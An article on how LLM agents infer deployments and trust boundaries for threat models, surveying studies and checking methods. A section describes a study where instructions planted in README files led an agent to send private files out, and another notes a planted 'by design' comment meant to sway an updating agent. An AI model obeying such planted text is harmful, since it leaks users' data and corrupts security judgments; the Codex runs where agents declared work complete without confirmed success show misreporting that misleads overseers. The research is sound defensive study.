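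OpenAI's threat-modelling skill, listed on skills.sh as *security-threat-model*, also tells the agent to collect or infer the intended use, deployment model, internet exposure and authentication expectations. The agent must support every claim about the system's architecture with evidence from the repository and state its assumptions explicitly. The copy on Smithery adds that if assumptions remain unresolved, the agent should mark its recommendations as conditional. Before finishing, the agent must also confirm that the report reflects the user's clarifications, or that the user gave none. Without this check, a later reader might assume that a user who didn't respond had agreed.

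GitLab's Threat Model Agent asks a member of staff about a planned or existing feature, then drafts a data flow diagram and a table of threats. The user has to confirm each threat before the agent includes it. The agent follows the PASTA threat-modelling method, sorts threats into the STRIDE categories and checks the document against 22 requirements. The feature's team then compares the draft with how the feature really works, and GitLab's security engineers carry out a separate review. GitLab advises staff to choose a model at least as capable as Anthropic's Opus 5, because smaller models cover noticeably fewer threats.

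Each starting point leaves different gaps:

| Starting point | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | Whom the maintainers expect to reach the system, and what they require of operators | Whether the code works as described, and whether operators follow the instructions |
| Source code | Entry points, default values and the checks that exist | Whether a caller is a colleague or a stranger, and which risks the maintainers accept |
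| Conversation with developers | Intentions, unwritten assumptions and private deployments | What the developers have forgotten, and how strangers deploy the software |

GitLab's staff can ask the people who built a feature and, for its hosted service, the people who run it. A researcher scanning other people's projects usually can't ask either group, so documentation is the best available substitute. It is a poor substitute when it is out of date, but anyone can check what it says, which isn't true of a conversation with a developer.

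A skill called *threat model*, listed on the site mcpservers.org, is designed to combine code and conversation. The agent can start from the code and finish with a list of questions for the system's owner that it couldn't answer from the code, or start by interviewing the owner and finish with a list of statements it couldn't verify in the code. An agent that starts from documentation should produce both lists. For APISIX, it can check in the code whether the Admin API refuses calls from other machines by default, but it has to ask the maintainers how they will treat a report about the sample key.

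## How the inference goes wrong, and how often

An LLM agent that infers a deployment from documentation may, without good reason, trust a caller and miss a real vulnerability, or distrust a caller and produce reports that the maintainers will reject. The same careless reading can cause either error, depending on the page.

### Gaps, tutorials and advice

When a manual doesn't specify who can reach a port, a language model can easily make up a plausible answer. *Threat Modeling with LLMs*, a blog post about a summer research project at Carnegie Mellon University, identifies this as the core problem with existing tools, because LLMs "often invent context". A model that receives only a description of a system adds details, and the resulting threat model sounds convincing to anyone who doesn't know the system. *ThreatForest* (2026) presents a group of agents that build attack trees from a project's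 repository. It warns that the agents can invent threats that do not apply, but it does not measure how often this happens.

Models also guess when they read code. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested how well LLMs recognise false alarms from code scanners. In one case, a program built a file path from a value that seemed to come from a user's request. A model that saw only the flagged file assumed that the user controlled the value and reported a vulnerability. An agent with access to the rest of the code opened the helper class that supplied the value and found that it always returned the same word. An agent that reads manuals can make the same mistake if the manual doesn't explain who writes a setting.

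Reviewers usually discover invented claims when they open the cited source. For example, a draft might claim that the worker nodes communicate over an isolated network but cite a page that only explains how to start the workers.

Even an accurate tutorial can mislead an agent. A quick-start guide helps a newcomer get the software running on one machine, so its writers may leave out authentication or have the program accept only local connections. An agent that mistakes this for a production setup may conclude that any stranger can send commands because authentication is missing, or that no stranger can because the program accepts only local connections. But the agent can't ignore tutorials, because people copy them into production. Ray's Kubernetes guide, which encouraged operators to open the dashboard on every network interface, was good evidence of how people would install Ray. The agent's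 mistake is to record a tutorial's settings without noting that they came from a tutorial. A reviewer can suspect this mistake when quick-start pages and sample files are the only sources for a claim about exposure or authentication.

An agent may also report advice as fact. vLLM's maintainers recommend putting a reverse proxy in front of the server, but the claim "Outsiders cannot reach the function that pauses the server" is true only where the operator has followed that advice. A reader can recognize this error when the source uses "should" or "we recommend" and the claim uses "is" or "cannot".

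The opposite error is to treat every missing safeguard as a vulnerability. Xiong and Zhang examined ten cases in which agents had wrongly confirmed an alarm about a website's cookies, the small records that a browser stores and sends back. In four of them, the agent reported a vulnerability solely because the program had not set an option that limits when browsers send the cookie, and did not try to construct a working attack. Xiong and Zhang call this "overly conservative threat modeling". They also suggest that, in other cases, agents dismissed real vulnerabilities because they inferred protections that did not exist.

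### Versions, code and competing deployments

Two pages of documentation can contradict each other and both be correct if they describe different releases. Ray 2.61 requires authentication by default but Ray 2.52 does not, so an agent that opens the wrong page will get the attacker's starting capabilities wrong. A model may also rely on what it learned in training, which could describe an older release. The error looks well sourced in a finished draft, and a reviewer will notice it only by comparing the cited page's version with the one in the draft's header.

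Documentation and code can disagree within a single version. vLLM's developers intended its port for moving cached data to use a private address, but PyTorch exposed the port on every network interface. An agent that read only the manual would have described the private address and missed the exposure.

Reading the code doesn't always settle the matter, though. In another of Xiong and Zhang's cases, a program's code defaulted to a weak encryption method unless the configuration file named another. The model that saw only the code reported weak encryption. The agent found the configuration file, saw that it selected a stronger method, and correctly dismissed the alarm. In an inferred threat model, readers can notice and check such a conflict only if the agent keeps both claims with their sources.

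It is harder to spot when an agent has modeled only one of several common deployments, because every claim in the draft may be true. An accurate threat model of vLLM on a private cluster can give the wrong verdict for a laptop or a public service. The reviewer has to look for what is missing, such as a second deployment or a list of the settings that would change the verdicts. Modeling only the private cluster is a factual mistake only if the agent presents the result as the threat model for vLLM as a whole.

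### Instructions planted in the documentation

An agent that reads documentation is open to prompt injection, because an attacker may have written part of what it reads. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with README files from 500 public repositories, spread evenly over five programming languages. The researchers added instructions to copies of these files, telling the agent to send private files to an outside server. They then had an agent install the software by following the altered READMEs. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and could use a terminal, the file system and the network. Attacks succeeded up to 85 percent of the time, with success counted only if private data left the machine.

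They also ran four other models in a simulation, where the models called a function that would have leaked data in 46 to 79 percent of attempts. These figures are not comparable with the 85 percent, because the simulation did not require data to leave the machine.

None of the 15 human reviewers identified a planted instruction as suspicious either. The reviewers, mostly graduate students in technical subjects, each reviewed three of the altered files, and in about half of the 45 reviews they commented on nothing unusual. However, the researchers had asked them to improve the files' clarity and hadn't mentioned security. The result is therefore better evidence about ordinary proofreading than about security review, but most changes to documentation probably receive ordinary proofreading.

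Kao and colleagues then tested automatic detectors. They tried 12 scanners from LLM Guard, an open-source security toolkit, and six LLMs, which they simply asked whether each file was safe. Eight of the scanners detected none of the attacks. The table shows the share of files that the other four scanners and the LLMs flagged as unsafe:

| Detector | Harmless files | Instructions in the file | Instructions behind a link |
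|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner for personal data | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Scanner for program code | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Scanner for forbidden words | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Scanner for prompt injection | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

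Kao and colleagues conclude that no detector was reliable without too many false alarms. That is fair for the scanners, which flagged harmless installation guides because they contain commands and addresses. It is a little harsh on GPT-4o and o3, which caught nine in ten of the instructions placed directly in a file and flagged nothing harmless. The two models did worse when the instructions were on linked pages, which matters for threat modelling because an agent that gathers documentation follows links. The models are also old and were asked only a minimal question, so the researchers present the LLM results as a lower bound.

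The study covers agents that carry out installation instructions. An agent that only drafts a threat model doesn't need private files or network access beyond the documentation, and without them it has little to leak. But an attacker might want to corrupt the threat model, for example by getting the agent to list a dangerous input as trusted. Kao and colleagues did not test this. A false statement about a deployment needn't contain any instruction, so a detector that looks for instructions could miss it. Official documentation offers some protection because the maintainers control it, but in one of the study's scenarios a contributor slips text past them in a proposed change. A reviewer should be wary of a claim supported only by a recently changed passage or an outside page that the agent reached through a link.

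### How many known threats the models find

Researchers have mostly measured LLM-written threat models by how many known threats they contain. An early workshop paper, *Facilitating Threat Modeling by Leveraging Large Language Models* (Elsharef, Zeng and Gu, 2024), explored using LLMs for threat modeling but, according to *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025), lacked a comprehensive evaluation. *ACSE-Eval* introduced a much larger test, built from 100 designs for systems on Amazon's cloud. Pairs of security engineers wrote the reference threat models, and the whole dataset took more than 2,500 hours of expert work. Six LLMs then had to write a threat model for each system from the code that sets it up.

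GPT-4.1 did best overall when it also received three worked examples and a diagram in code form. The table shows how much of the experts' answers it recovered:

| What the model had to name | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| STRIDE categories | 98.7% |
| Categories from the OWASP Top 10, a list of common web security risks | 90.0% |
| Affected Amazon services | 56.0% |
| Techniques from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods | 49.9% |
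| Weakness types from the CWE catalogue | 39.1% |

The score falls as the answer becomes more specific. STRIDE has only six categories, so a long threat model will probably touch on most of them. A trust boundary is a specific claim about a specific component, so the 56 percent for affected services is a better guide to how well models identify one than the 98.7 percent for STRIDE categories. Even the 56 percent overstates how well an agent would do from a manual, because the models were given setup code that described the deployment, and the agent would have to infer it first.

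Information about the deployment should improve a threat model. *Secure By Design* (Oswald, 2026), a paper from the security training organisation SANS, examines LLM-written threat models of technical design documents, particularly when the LLM also receives information about the infrastructure and deployment environment. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of extra documentation in general. They applied their own GPT-5-based tool to a practice banking application with 63 deliberate vulnerabilities. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat in the threat model described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

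With only a data flow diagram, the tool covered 46 of the 63 vulnerabilities (73.0 percent). Microsoft's conventional threat-modelling tool, which doesn't use an LLM, covered 35. Adding some project documentation raised the LLM tool's total to 54 (85.7 percent). Adding more reduced it to 52, but the two runs together covered 58 (92.1 percent), because each found vulnerabilities that the other missed. Munshi and colleagues saw a sharper drop in a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose STRIDE score fell from 57.6 to 19.6 percent when they added three examples to its prompt.

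Adamov and colleagues leave false alarms out of these scores, arguing that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching vulnerability. That is reasonable for a design exercise, where the aim is to think of everything, but it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to use the threat model to reject reports. A tool that labeled every input as attacker-controlled could score very well on a deliberately vulnerable application, where every listed flaw counts regardless of who can reach it.

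The Carnegie Mellon project did count wrong threats, but only on one sample application with Gemini 2.5 Pro. About one in seven of the threats listed by StrideGPT, an existing tool, matched the reference list (a precision of 0.14), and it found 43 percent of the threats on that list. A new pipeline, in which the model interviewed the developer and the developer checked its output, reached a precision of 0.46 and found 86 percent. Judging by these percentages, the reference list probably had only seven threats, and the researcher considers the sample too small to mean anything. Still, the size of the gap fits the idea that StrideGPT did worse because it lacked knowledge of the system.

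Low precision can also mean that the reference list is incomplete. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* compared the output of o1, o3 and Claude Sonnet with 745 known threats to 24 systems. The models found some plausible threats missing from the list, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work.

### How well agents recognise false alarms

Xiong and Zhang's study comes closer to boundary inference, because the models had to decide whether a reported flaw was real, which often meant deciding who controlled a value. They combined three agent frameworks with three models and tested them first on the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 of which contain a deliberate vulnerability. At least one of four conventional scanners flagged 98.3 percent of the 1,325 harmless programs.

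The best combination, the SWE-agent framework with Claude Sonnet 4, reduced this to 6.3 percent. The same model without a framework reduced it only to 23.0 percent. The researchers examined 256 programs on which the agent corrected a mistake the model had made alone. In about half of them, the agent had read at least one file besides the flagged one, such as a helper class or a configuration file.

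The same agent also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 real vulnerabilities it assessed, or 22.25 percent. It dismissed only 1.10 percent of the flaws that let an attacker insert database commands, where the evidence is a visible path through the code, but 77.11 percent of the "trust boundary violations".

In the benchmark, a trust boundary violation is a coding weakness in which a program mixes trusted and untrusted data in one place, so that later code may trust all of it. The agents did not have to infer who could reach a deployed system, so the last figure above does not measure how well they do that. However, Xiong and Zhang's explanation for the high error rates does apply to deployments. They note that weaknesses of this kind often require domain knowledge, configuration context or threat modelling, and suggest that the agent may have dismissed some of them as matters of best practice. The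 agent was thus far less reliable where the verdict depended on something besides the flow of data through the code.

Results varied with the model on a sample of 50 alarms from real Java projects. GPT-5 in the OpenHands framework recognised 93.3 percent of the false alarms but dismissed twice as many real vulnerabilities as it kept. DeepSeek Chat in the same framework dismissed no real vulnerabilities but recognised only 38.7 percent of the false alarms. A team that reports only the reduction in false alarms would prefer GPT-5 without learning how many real vulnerabilities it dismissed.

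The strongest result comes from 50 alarms in C and C++ projects, all in code fixed after the model's training data ends. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 95.5 percent of the false alarms, and 95.5 percent of the alarms it dismissed were false. Claude Sonnet 4 alone recognised 36.4 percent, even when given all the files the agent had opened, so the advantage came from reading in steps and following up each finding. When the researchers stopped the agent from moving between files, the share of correct verdicts fell from 96 to 44 percent.

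By contrast, the agent lost no correct verdicts on these 50 alarms when it was blocked from reading configuration files. The verdicts depended on facts in the source code, such as the size of a number or whether the program used a variable. An agent could therefore do equally well without knowing anything about deployments, which limits what the 95.5 percent can show about them. The reference verdicts were also uncertain, since two human raters initially disagreed on 7 of the 50 alarms and settled them by discussion.

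### Antiproof's missing figure

Shakevsky and colleagues report no separate accuracy figure for the deployments and trust boundaries that Antiproof's agents inferred. They say future work may make its LLM-generated threat models more accurate, which they expect would reduce cost and false positives.

Antiproof's other results don't show how often its agents infer the wrong threat model. It detected 64 of 66 known vulnerabilities, but that measures how well it searches code for flaws that people had already accepted as real. In the scan of 50 projects, it found 17,574 candidates and produced 510 proofs of exploitability. Each proof shows that an attack worked on a test installation, but if the agents inferred the wrong deployment, the attack may have worked on a system that nobody runs.

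The researchers selected 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and 12 had CVE numbers by publication. Those 12 are encouraging because someone outside the project accepted the report for a public listing. They don't give an error rate, since disclosure was still under way and a flaw can have a CVE number while its maintainers reject it, as in the Ray dispute. They also don't measure how many real vulnerabilities the agents may have put out of scope.

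A direct measure of accuracy would be the share of inferred boundaries that maintainers confirm. The Apache Software Foundation's drafts come close to providing this, because maintainers answered the open questions in some of them. But the published counts show how many claims needed an answer, not how many of the drafts' guesses the maintainers found to be wrong.

Some studies do measure a part of the task:

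| Measure | Studies | Does it bear on boundary inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of known threats or vulnerabilities | Adamov and colleagues; Munshi and colleagues | Weakly. The models received a description of the system, and wrong threats cost nothing |
| Agreement with experts on affected components | Munshi and colleagues | Partly. A boundary also belongs to a specific component |
| Effect on false alarms | Xiong and Zhang | Partly. It tests who controls a value in the code, but seldom who can reach the system |
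| Accuracy in listing an AI agent's capabilities | *ACaM* (2026) | Partly. It concerns what an actor can do, not where the actor stands |
| Correct STRIDE labels | Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* | No. The threat is given, and the model only names its type |
| Quality of the written report | *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) | No. A complete report can describe the wrong deployment |

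*ACaM* is the most recent of these and compares three ways of working out what an AI agent can do. Its scores combine precision with the share of correct answers found, and 1 is perfect. Over the ten unmodified agents in the test, an LLM alone averaged 0.81, conventional code analysis 0.94, and the full system 0.97. On one agent, code analysis alone scored 0.66 and the LLM 0.72, while the full system reached 0.89. It is therefore better to have a program extract facts from code where possible and to use the LLM for cases the program handles badly. However, no program can determine from the code who will call it in the future.

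The labelling study is useful mainly as a warning about small models. Pourhanifeh and colleagues tested eight open models in 52 configurations on six threats to 5G mobile networks. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were "neither consistent nor sufficient" for reliable threat modelling, and extra training on security or telecommunications texts didn't consistently help. Some models also answered instead of abstaining when they could not determine a valid answer. Six threats is a small sample, and the models were much smaller than the ones that run most agents.

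### Shostack's doubts and the best reply

Adam Shostack, who refined the four questions, wrote in *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service* (Shostack + Friends Blog) that he did not expect decent threat modelling from chatbots soon. His technical reasons included the quality of the training data and the limits on how much text a model can attend to. He also warned that small, meaningless changes in wording can alter the output dramatically.

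His stronger objection is that judging a threat model takes skill in threat modelling, and that people tend to believe a confident tone. LLMs sound confident whether or not they are right, and their output is usually tedious, so readers get bored just when they need to pay attention. The people most likely to want an automatic threat model are therefore among the least able to check it.

Shostack also doubts that good test scores would settle the matter. He cites a paper on "Potemkin understanding", according to which passing a test demonstrates understanding only if LLMs misunderstand things in the ways people do. In the study of report quality, two of the researchers scored LLM-written threat-model reports by hand, and GPT-5 mini met every criterion. For full marks on threats, a report needed at least five distinct threats, each fully documented, including an identifier, a STRIDE category,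 an entry point and a mitigation. A person who could fill in all of that would probably understand the system, but an LLM can fill in a form easily, so the same score is weaker evidence of understanding.

Shostack himself concedes that an LLM may improve security compared with no threat modelling or with untrained people doing it. That is often the right comparison for open-source software, where a mediocre inferred threat model can still be the best one available. More than half of the developers whom Kaur and colleagues interviewed had at least one project with no threat modelling.

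*Threat Modeling with LLMs* gives the best reply to the technical doubts. It describes a pipeline, built over a summer, for getting missing facts from a human, and predicts that better models will make the pipeline unnecessary. A coding agent can read the whole repository, trace the data flows and answer most of its own questions. Xiong and Zhang's results support this, because the same model recognised 95.5 percent of false alarms when it could explore the code, up from 36.4 percent when it couldn't. Most of the published accuracy figures also come from models that are now at least a year old, and newer ones would probably do better.

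The reply is convincing for facts that are written down somewhere but much weaker for facts about deployment, such as whether a company's firewall blocks the worker port or whether maintainers will defend a default setting. A more capable model can't read a firewall rule that exists only on someone else's network. It can at most identify the fact as missing and mark its answer as a guess, and a benchmark that rewards coverage gives no credit for that.

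## Checking an inferred threat model

Nobody has published how often LLM agents infer a deployment incorrectly, so anyone who wants to rely on an inferred threat model has to check it individually. The table lists four ways to do this, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each claim to its source | Invented claims, pages for the wrong version, advice reported as fact | Mistakes in the documentation itself; anything the draft leaves out |
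| Compare the model with a running copy | Wrong defaults, open ports that the manual doesn't mention | How other people run the software; what the maintainers accept as a vulnerability |
| Apply the model to past reports | Claims so broad that they would reject real vulnerabilities | Kinds of flaw that nobody has reported yet |
| Ask the maintainers | Wrong guesses about intentions and accepted risks | What the maintainers have forgotten, and how strangers deploy the software |

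The order is only rough. Running a faithful copy of a model server may require renting a GPU, while a young project may have so few past reports that it is quicker to read them first. Asking the maintainers should still come last, because a volunteer who has to correct an obvious misreading may not answer the next question.

### Tracing claims to their sources

For each claim, a reviewer opens the cited page and checks that it belongs to the right version and that its wording supports the claim. This catches most errors from careless reading, such as assuming an isolated network that the manual never mentions.

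Reviewers can check a threat model quickly only if its references are exact. Apache APISIX's threat model cites lines 59 to 63 of a configuration file for one claim, but the model applies to the main branch on a given date, and line numbers there shift when developers edit the file. Apache Magpie's maintainers tie their model to one commit, which permanently identifies a single state of the code, so later reviewers can open the same text. Provenance tags need to be exact too. Apache Magpie's published test cases for its drafting skill cover the four tags "with no hedge variants", which is sensible because a reviewer can't do much with a claim tagged "mostly documented".

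If the source doesn't support a claim, the reviewer should change its tag to "inferred" and add an open question. The reviewer shouldn't delete the claim, because it may still be true.

A second LLM agent can do much of the tracing, preferably one that receives only the claim and the cited page. If it also reads the first agent's reasoning, it may repeat the same error. Neither agent is likely to notice a false statement that an attacker has planted in the documentation, because the claim will match the cited page. Tracing also can't reveal omissions, such as a second common deployment that the draft ignores.

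### What a clean sample proves

A reviewer with too many claims to trace can check a random sample. Suppose a fraction *p* of all the claims are wrong and the reviewer checks *n* of them. The chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 36 clean checks, the approximation gives 3/36, or 8.3 percent, and the exact formula gives 8.0 percent. So a reviewer who finds no errors in 36 claims still can't rule out that about one claim in twelve is wrong. But if the true error rate were above 8 percent, the chance of finding no errors would have been less than one in twenty. With ten clean checks, the upper bound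 is 26 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent takes about 300.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer draws the claims at random from a much larger set. Magpie's model has only 36 claimed properties, so a reviewer who checked all of them would have no sampling uncertainty. For a model with 98 claims, roughly the number in APISIX's, a random sample of 36 with no errors still allows for up to six wrong claims.

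The bound also assumes that errors are independent, but an agent that misreads one page may get every claim based on that page wrong. Thirty-six claims from five pages are therefore weaker evidence than 36 claims from 36 pages. The bound also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only 80 percent of them, the bound rises from 8 percent to 10 percent.

The formula gives every claim the same weight, although a mistake about who can reach the worker port may do more harm than ten mistakes about log files. It is better to trace every claim that could be used to reject a report and sample only the rest.

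### Comparing the model with a running copy

The simplest way to check an inferred threat model is to install the software as the manual describes, list the ports it opens, and send an ordinary request without credentials from the attacker's position. For vLLM, listing the open ports would have shown PyTorch listening on every network interface, even though the operator had chosen a private address. For APISIX, one harmless request from another machine can test whether the Admin API refuses outsiders by default.

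Shakevsky and colleagues needed a more elaborate setup for Antiproof, because its agents also attack the running copy of the target. They call this copy a validation environment, and researchers can use it to test a reported vulnerability safely. The LLM agent that prepares it must install the real software instead of a simplified imitation, and may not quietly switch to a release in which the developers have fixed the flaw. Ordinary programs then compare the copy's version, dependencies, feature settings and deployment options with those in the report.

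Another LLM agent, the environment verifier, reviews the result before anyone attempts a proof. It reads the report, the environment's files, the installation record and primary sources about the target. It may send well-formed requests but no attacks or malformed input. It accepts the environment only if direct evidence establishes all four requirements below. The examples of failures do not come from the paper.

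| Requirement | What the verifier must establish | An environment that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Target identity | The environment runs the reported project, version and component, with the right platform, build settings, dependencies and entry point | The right release of vLLM, built without the affected feature |
| Deployment | The installation record matches this environment and its files, and the environment starts, becomes ready and shuts down properly in isolation | A record left over from an earlier build |
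| Attack path | Someone who holds only the privileges named in the report can get from the reported interface to the affected component | A server that starts correctly but has the affected port closed |
| Proof authority | The target or its operating system produces the evidence of success, and the attacking program can't produce it alone | A test that accepts the words "attack succeeded" from the attacker |

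The attack-path requirement is the most useful for checking a threat model. If the agents have inferred that outsiders can reach a port, the verifier must confirm this on a real installation; a successful start and the right version number aren't enough. But the verifier takes the attacker's privileges from the report. If the report wrongly gives the attacker an account on the internal network, the environment can satisfy all four requirements despite the error.

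The deployment requirement is also narrower than its name suggests. It requires that this installation work and match its record, but not that many operators run the software the same way. The verifier's general task includes judging realism, and the researchers review every environment by hand, so either may catch an absurd setup. But the researchers don't report how often the verifier accepted an environment that a person later rejected.

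The automated scan of all 50 projects cost $2,828, or about $57 per project. This covers the LLM agents, the environments and the proof attempts, but not the time people spent reviewing the environments.

### Confirming that the attacker gained a capability

Once an environment is ready, an LLM agent attacks it, and a small trusted program checks whether the attack worked. The program sets a challenge that the agent can meet only by gaining a particular capability. The challenge usually uses a random secret that nobody could realistically guess. The program then inspects the environment and ignores the agent's account of what happened.

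The program uses the secret differently for each capability. For file reading, the agent has to return a hidden secret. For file writing, the program gives the agent the secret and looks for it in a file that the agent shouldn't be able to create. For code execution, the program prepares a harmless script that records the secret only when it runs. For an authentication bypass, a proxy in front of the protected pages releases the secret only when a request gets through without authentication.

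One check tests for flaws that let an outsider make a server send requests to other machines. The trusted program gives the agent a secret and listens for it elsewhere on the test network. The agent could cheat by sending the secret to the listener directly, so the program accepts it only if it comes from the target server.

These programs test for capabilities rather than kinds of bug, so researchers need only a few. According to Shakevsky and colleagues, the code-execution check alone can validate nine of the ten classes of weakness that attackers exploited most in 2025. The exception is cross-site scripting, in which the attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser. A reviewer can examine each program once and use it for hundreds of reports.

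An LLM agent's own judgement is a poor substitute for an outside check. Liang and colleagues ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex 216 times on known vulnerabilities in AI agents, and an outside program checked whether each attack had worked. The program confirmed success in only 83 runs. In another 92, the agent stopped because it considered its work complete, although the program had confirmed no success. It still had budget left in 88 of those 92 runs. The experiment used GPT-5.1-Codex, and newer models may judge their own work better, but an outside check takes so little effort that there is no good reason to drop it.

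Antiproof's check can't rule out that the attacker already had the capability before the attack. A control run could test this by giving another agent the same credentials and having it try to meet the challenge using only documented functions. If that agent succeeded, the proof would not show that the attack gave the attacker any new capability.

### From 17,574 candidates to 12 CVE numbers

The scan of 50 projects shows how much each stage filters out:

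| Stage | Number | What reaching it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the code search | 17,574 | The code matches a pattern associated with vulnerabilities |
| Proofs of vulnerability | 1,212 | The flaw breaks a security rule in a specially instrumented copy |
| Accepted proofs of exploitability | 510 | An attack gained a capability in an ordinary running copy |
| Findings selected for manual review and disclosure | 100 | The researchers chose to examine the finding |
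| CVE numbers at publication | 12 | The finding received a public identifier |

For a proof of vulnerability, Antiproof adds checks that crash the software when the flaw breaks the rule in question. A crash shows that a bug exists, but not that an outsider can exploit it. Only 2.9 percent of the candidates led to an accepted proof of exploitability.

Some of the findings lost along the way were real, since a model's safety filters may stop it from writing an exploit. Results also differed widely between projects. Antiproof produced 56 proofs of vulnerability and 49 of exploitability for vLLM, but 180 and 3 for the operating system FreeBSD. The low exploitability count for FreeBSD doesn't mean its bugs are harmless.

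An accepted proof is strong evidence that the attacker can gain the capability in that environment. It doesn't show that the environment is typical, because the agents chose the deployment. If they put the attacker on the same network as vLLM's worker nodes and the attacker gains code execution, the result doesn't show how many operators leave that network open. To learn that, an analyst needs evidence about actual installations, such as Oligo Security's count of exposed Ray servers or the settings in a widely copied guide.

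The proof also does not show that the finding is in scope. An attack that runs code through PyTorch from the workers' network would pass the code-execution check, even though PyTorch's maintainers regard this as intended behaviour. Antiproof produced six accepted proofs for PyTorch and two for Ray, but the published totals do not show which trust boundary each attack crossed.

Liang and colleagues judged security relevance and scope separately when they reviewed five candidates that their system had found in OpenHands, a coding agent. Two were valid and within the benchmark's scope, one was relevant to security but outside it, and two were false alarms. The system's precision was therefore 40 percent counting only the in-scope candidates as correct, or 60 percent counting all the security-relevant ones. Both percentages are worth reporting, although five candidates from one project are too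 few to estimate a general rate.

Attackers ignore scope, so a proof that an attack works matters to any operator whose installation resembles the test environment, even if the maintainers rule the attack out of scope. Proofs would be more informative if researchers repeated each one under the default configuration, the recommended one and any other common setup. An attack that works under the recommended configuration is much harder to dismiss than one that depends on an open internal network.

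The 100 selected findings don't establish how many of the 510 proofs are typical and in scope. The researchers say they limited the number because they lacked time, and they don't describe the selection as random, so the sampling formula doesn't apply.

### Replaying past reports

A back-test applies a new threat model to old reports and compares the resulting verdicts with what the project did. Apache Magpie had published no security advisories, so its maintainers used about 40 other items from its history, including issues, proposed code changes and alerts from the code scanner CodeQL. They assessed each item against the draft threat model without seeing its outcome, so that the outcome could not influence the verdict.

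Three claims in the draft would have closed reports about problems that the project had in fact fixed:

- The draft listed Magpie's development tools as unsupported. That would have closed a report about a test program that followed file links out of its sandbox, the restricted area meant to contain it.
- A disclaimer described certain rules against running commands as merely advisory. Its wording also covered the rules for the agent's file-editing tools, which the agent runtime does enforce, and the project had fixed a flaw in those rules.
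- Another disclaimer concerned limits on which part of Magpie may request an operation. It also covered the policy file that controls those operations, which the agent had once been able to edit.

The maintainers narrowed all three claims. In review, they narrowed two more that would have led to reports being closed even though they concerned protections Magpie promises. One said the container gateway was not a security boundary, which was broad enough to cover the promised separation between different projects' containers. The other was a rule for failures in outside dependencies, which could have led to a report being closed when malicious dependency code had escaped Magpie's containment. The back-test on 40 items exposed neither error, so a back-test of this size can't replace careful reading.

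The back-test also found problems that the project had fixed but that none of the draft's claimed properties covered. In one case, a comment with a crafted marker could crash a statistics dashboard. The maintainers added five claimed properties to fill these gaps, raising the total from 31 to 36.

After the November revision, the maintainers ran every fixed item through the threat model again, and none received a verdict that would have closed it. This confirms the revision broke nothing, but it is weak evidence that the threat model is accurate, because they had adjusted its claims to fit those same items. A fairer test would hold back the most recent reports until the draft was finished.

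The larger problem is that Magpie's test mainly detects threat models that wrongly reject valid reports. Most of the items were problems that the project had fixed, so a threat model that accepted every report would also have passed. The test would need to include reports that the maintainers rejected to show whether a threat model rejects bad ones.

The analyst must also decide which past outcomes count as correct. Magpie's maintainers treat a fix as sufficient reason not to close a report, which suits a project that has published no advisories. The rule would work badly for Ray, because Anyscale fixed four of the flaws reported in 2023 while denying that they were vulnerabilities. The analyst should use the maintainers' verdict if they have stated one, and rely on whether they made a fix only if they haven't.

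Ray's later browser flaw would have been a valuable test of a draft threat model. If the draft listed everyone who could send a request to Ray's dashboard as trusted, an analyst following it would have dismissed the report of the flaw, even though the maintainers accepted it. The analyst would then have had to narrow that trust assumption to exclude web pages open in a developer's browser.

Magpie's maintainers repeat the back-test whenever someone proposes a change to the threat model. If the new wording would dismiss a report of a problem that the project once fixed, they block the change until its author narrows the claim. The check is meant to stop an attack in which a reporter plants a comment such as "the team agreed this is by design" so that the agent updating the model will dismiss similar findings. It can stop such a change only if the project has already fixed a similar problem.

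### Asking the maintainers

Questions to maintainers work best when they include the guess made in the draft, so that the maintainers can confirm or correct it in a short reply. Ming Wen's answers about APISIX have the same date as the draft.

Ming Wen confirmed many of the guesses, including all five statements about what APISIX does not do to its host machine, such as sending data to a vendor, and all seven common misuse patterns.

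Other answers changed the model. One assumption in the draft was that some plugins were active by default, but no plugin handles traffic until an operator adds it to a route. A test on a fresh installation could have shown this without a question to the maintainers. The draft also listed a compromised log service as an attacker, and no test could have settled whether it belonged there. Ming Wen answered that operators trust the log services they choose, but that a malicious response from one must not hang or crash APISIX. The maintainers therefore removed the log service from the list of attackers and added the promise about malicious responses to the model. The published summaries don't give the original guess for every question, so readers can't calculate an error rate from them.

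A maintainer's answer can be wrong about the code. Potiuk suggested that reviewers of the APISIX document reread the answers and confirm that each one matched the right claim. This would catch copying errors but not mistaken answers. Magpie's maintainers checked each answer against the code. For example, they had to decide whether to count an unreviewed change to the main code as a possible attack. Someone answering from memory could easily have promised a second reviewer, but the repository's settings no longer required a second person's approval, so the maintainers made no such promise and kept the attack in the model.

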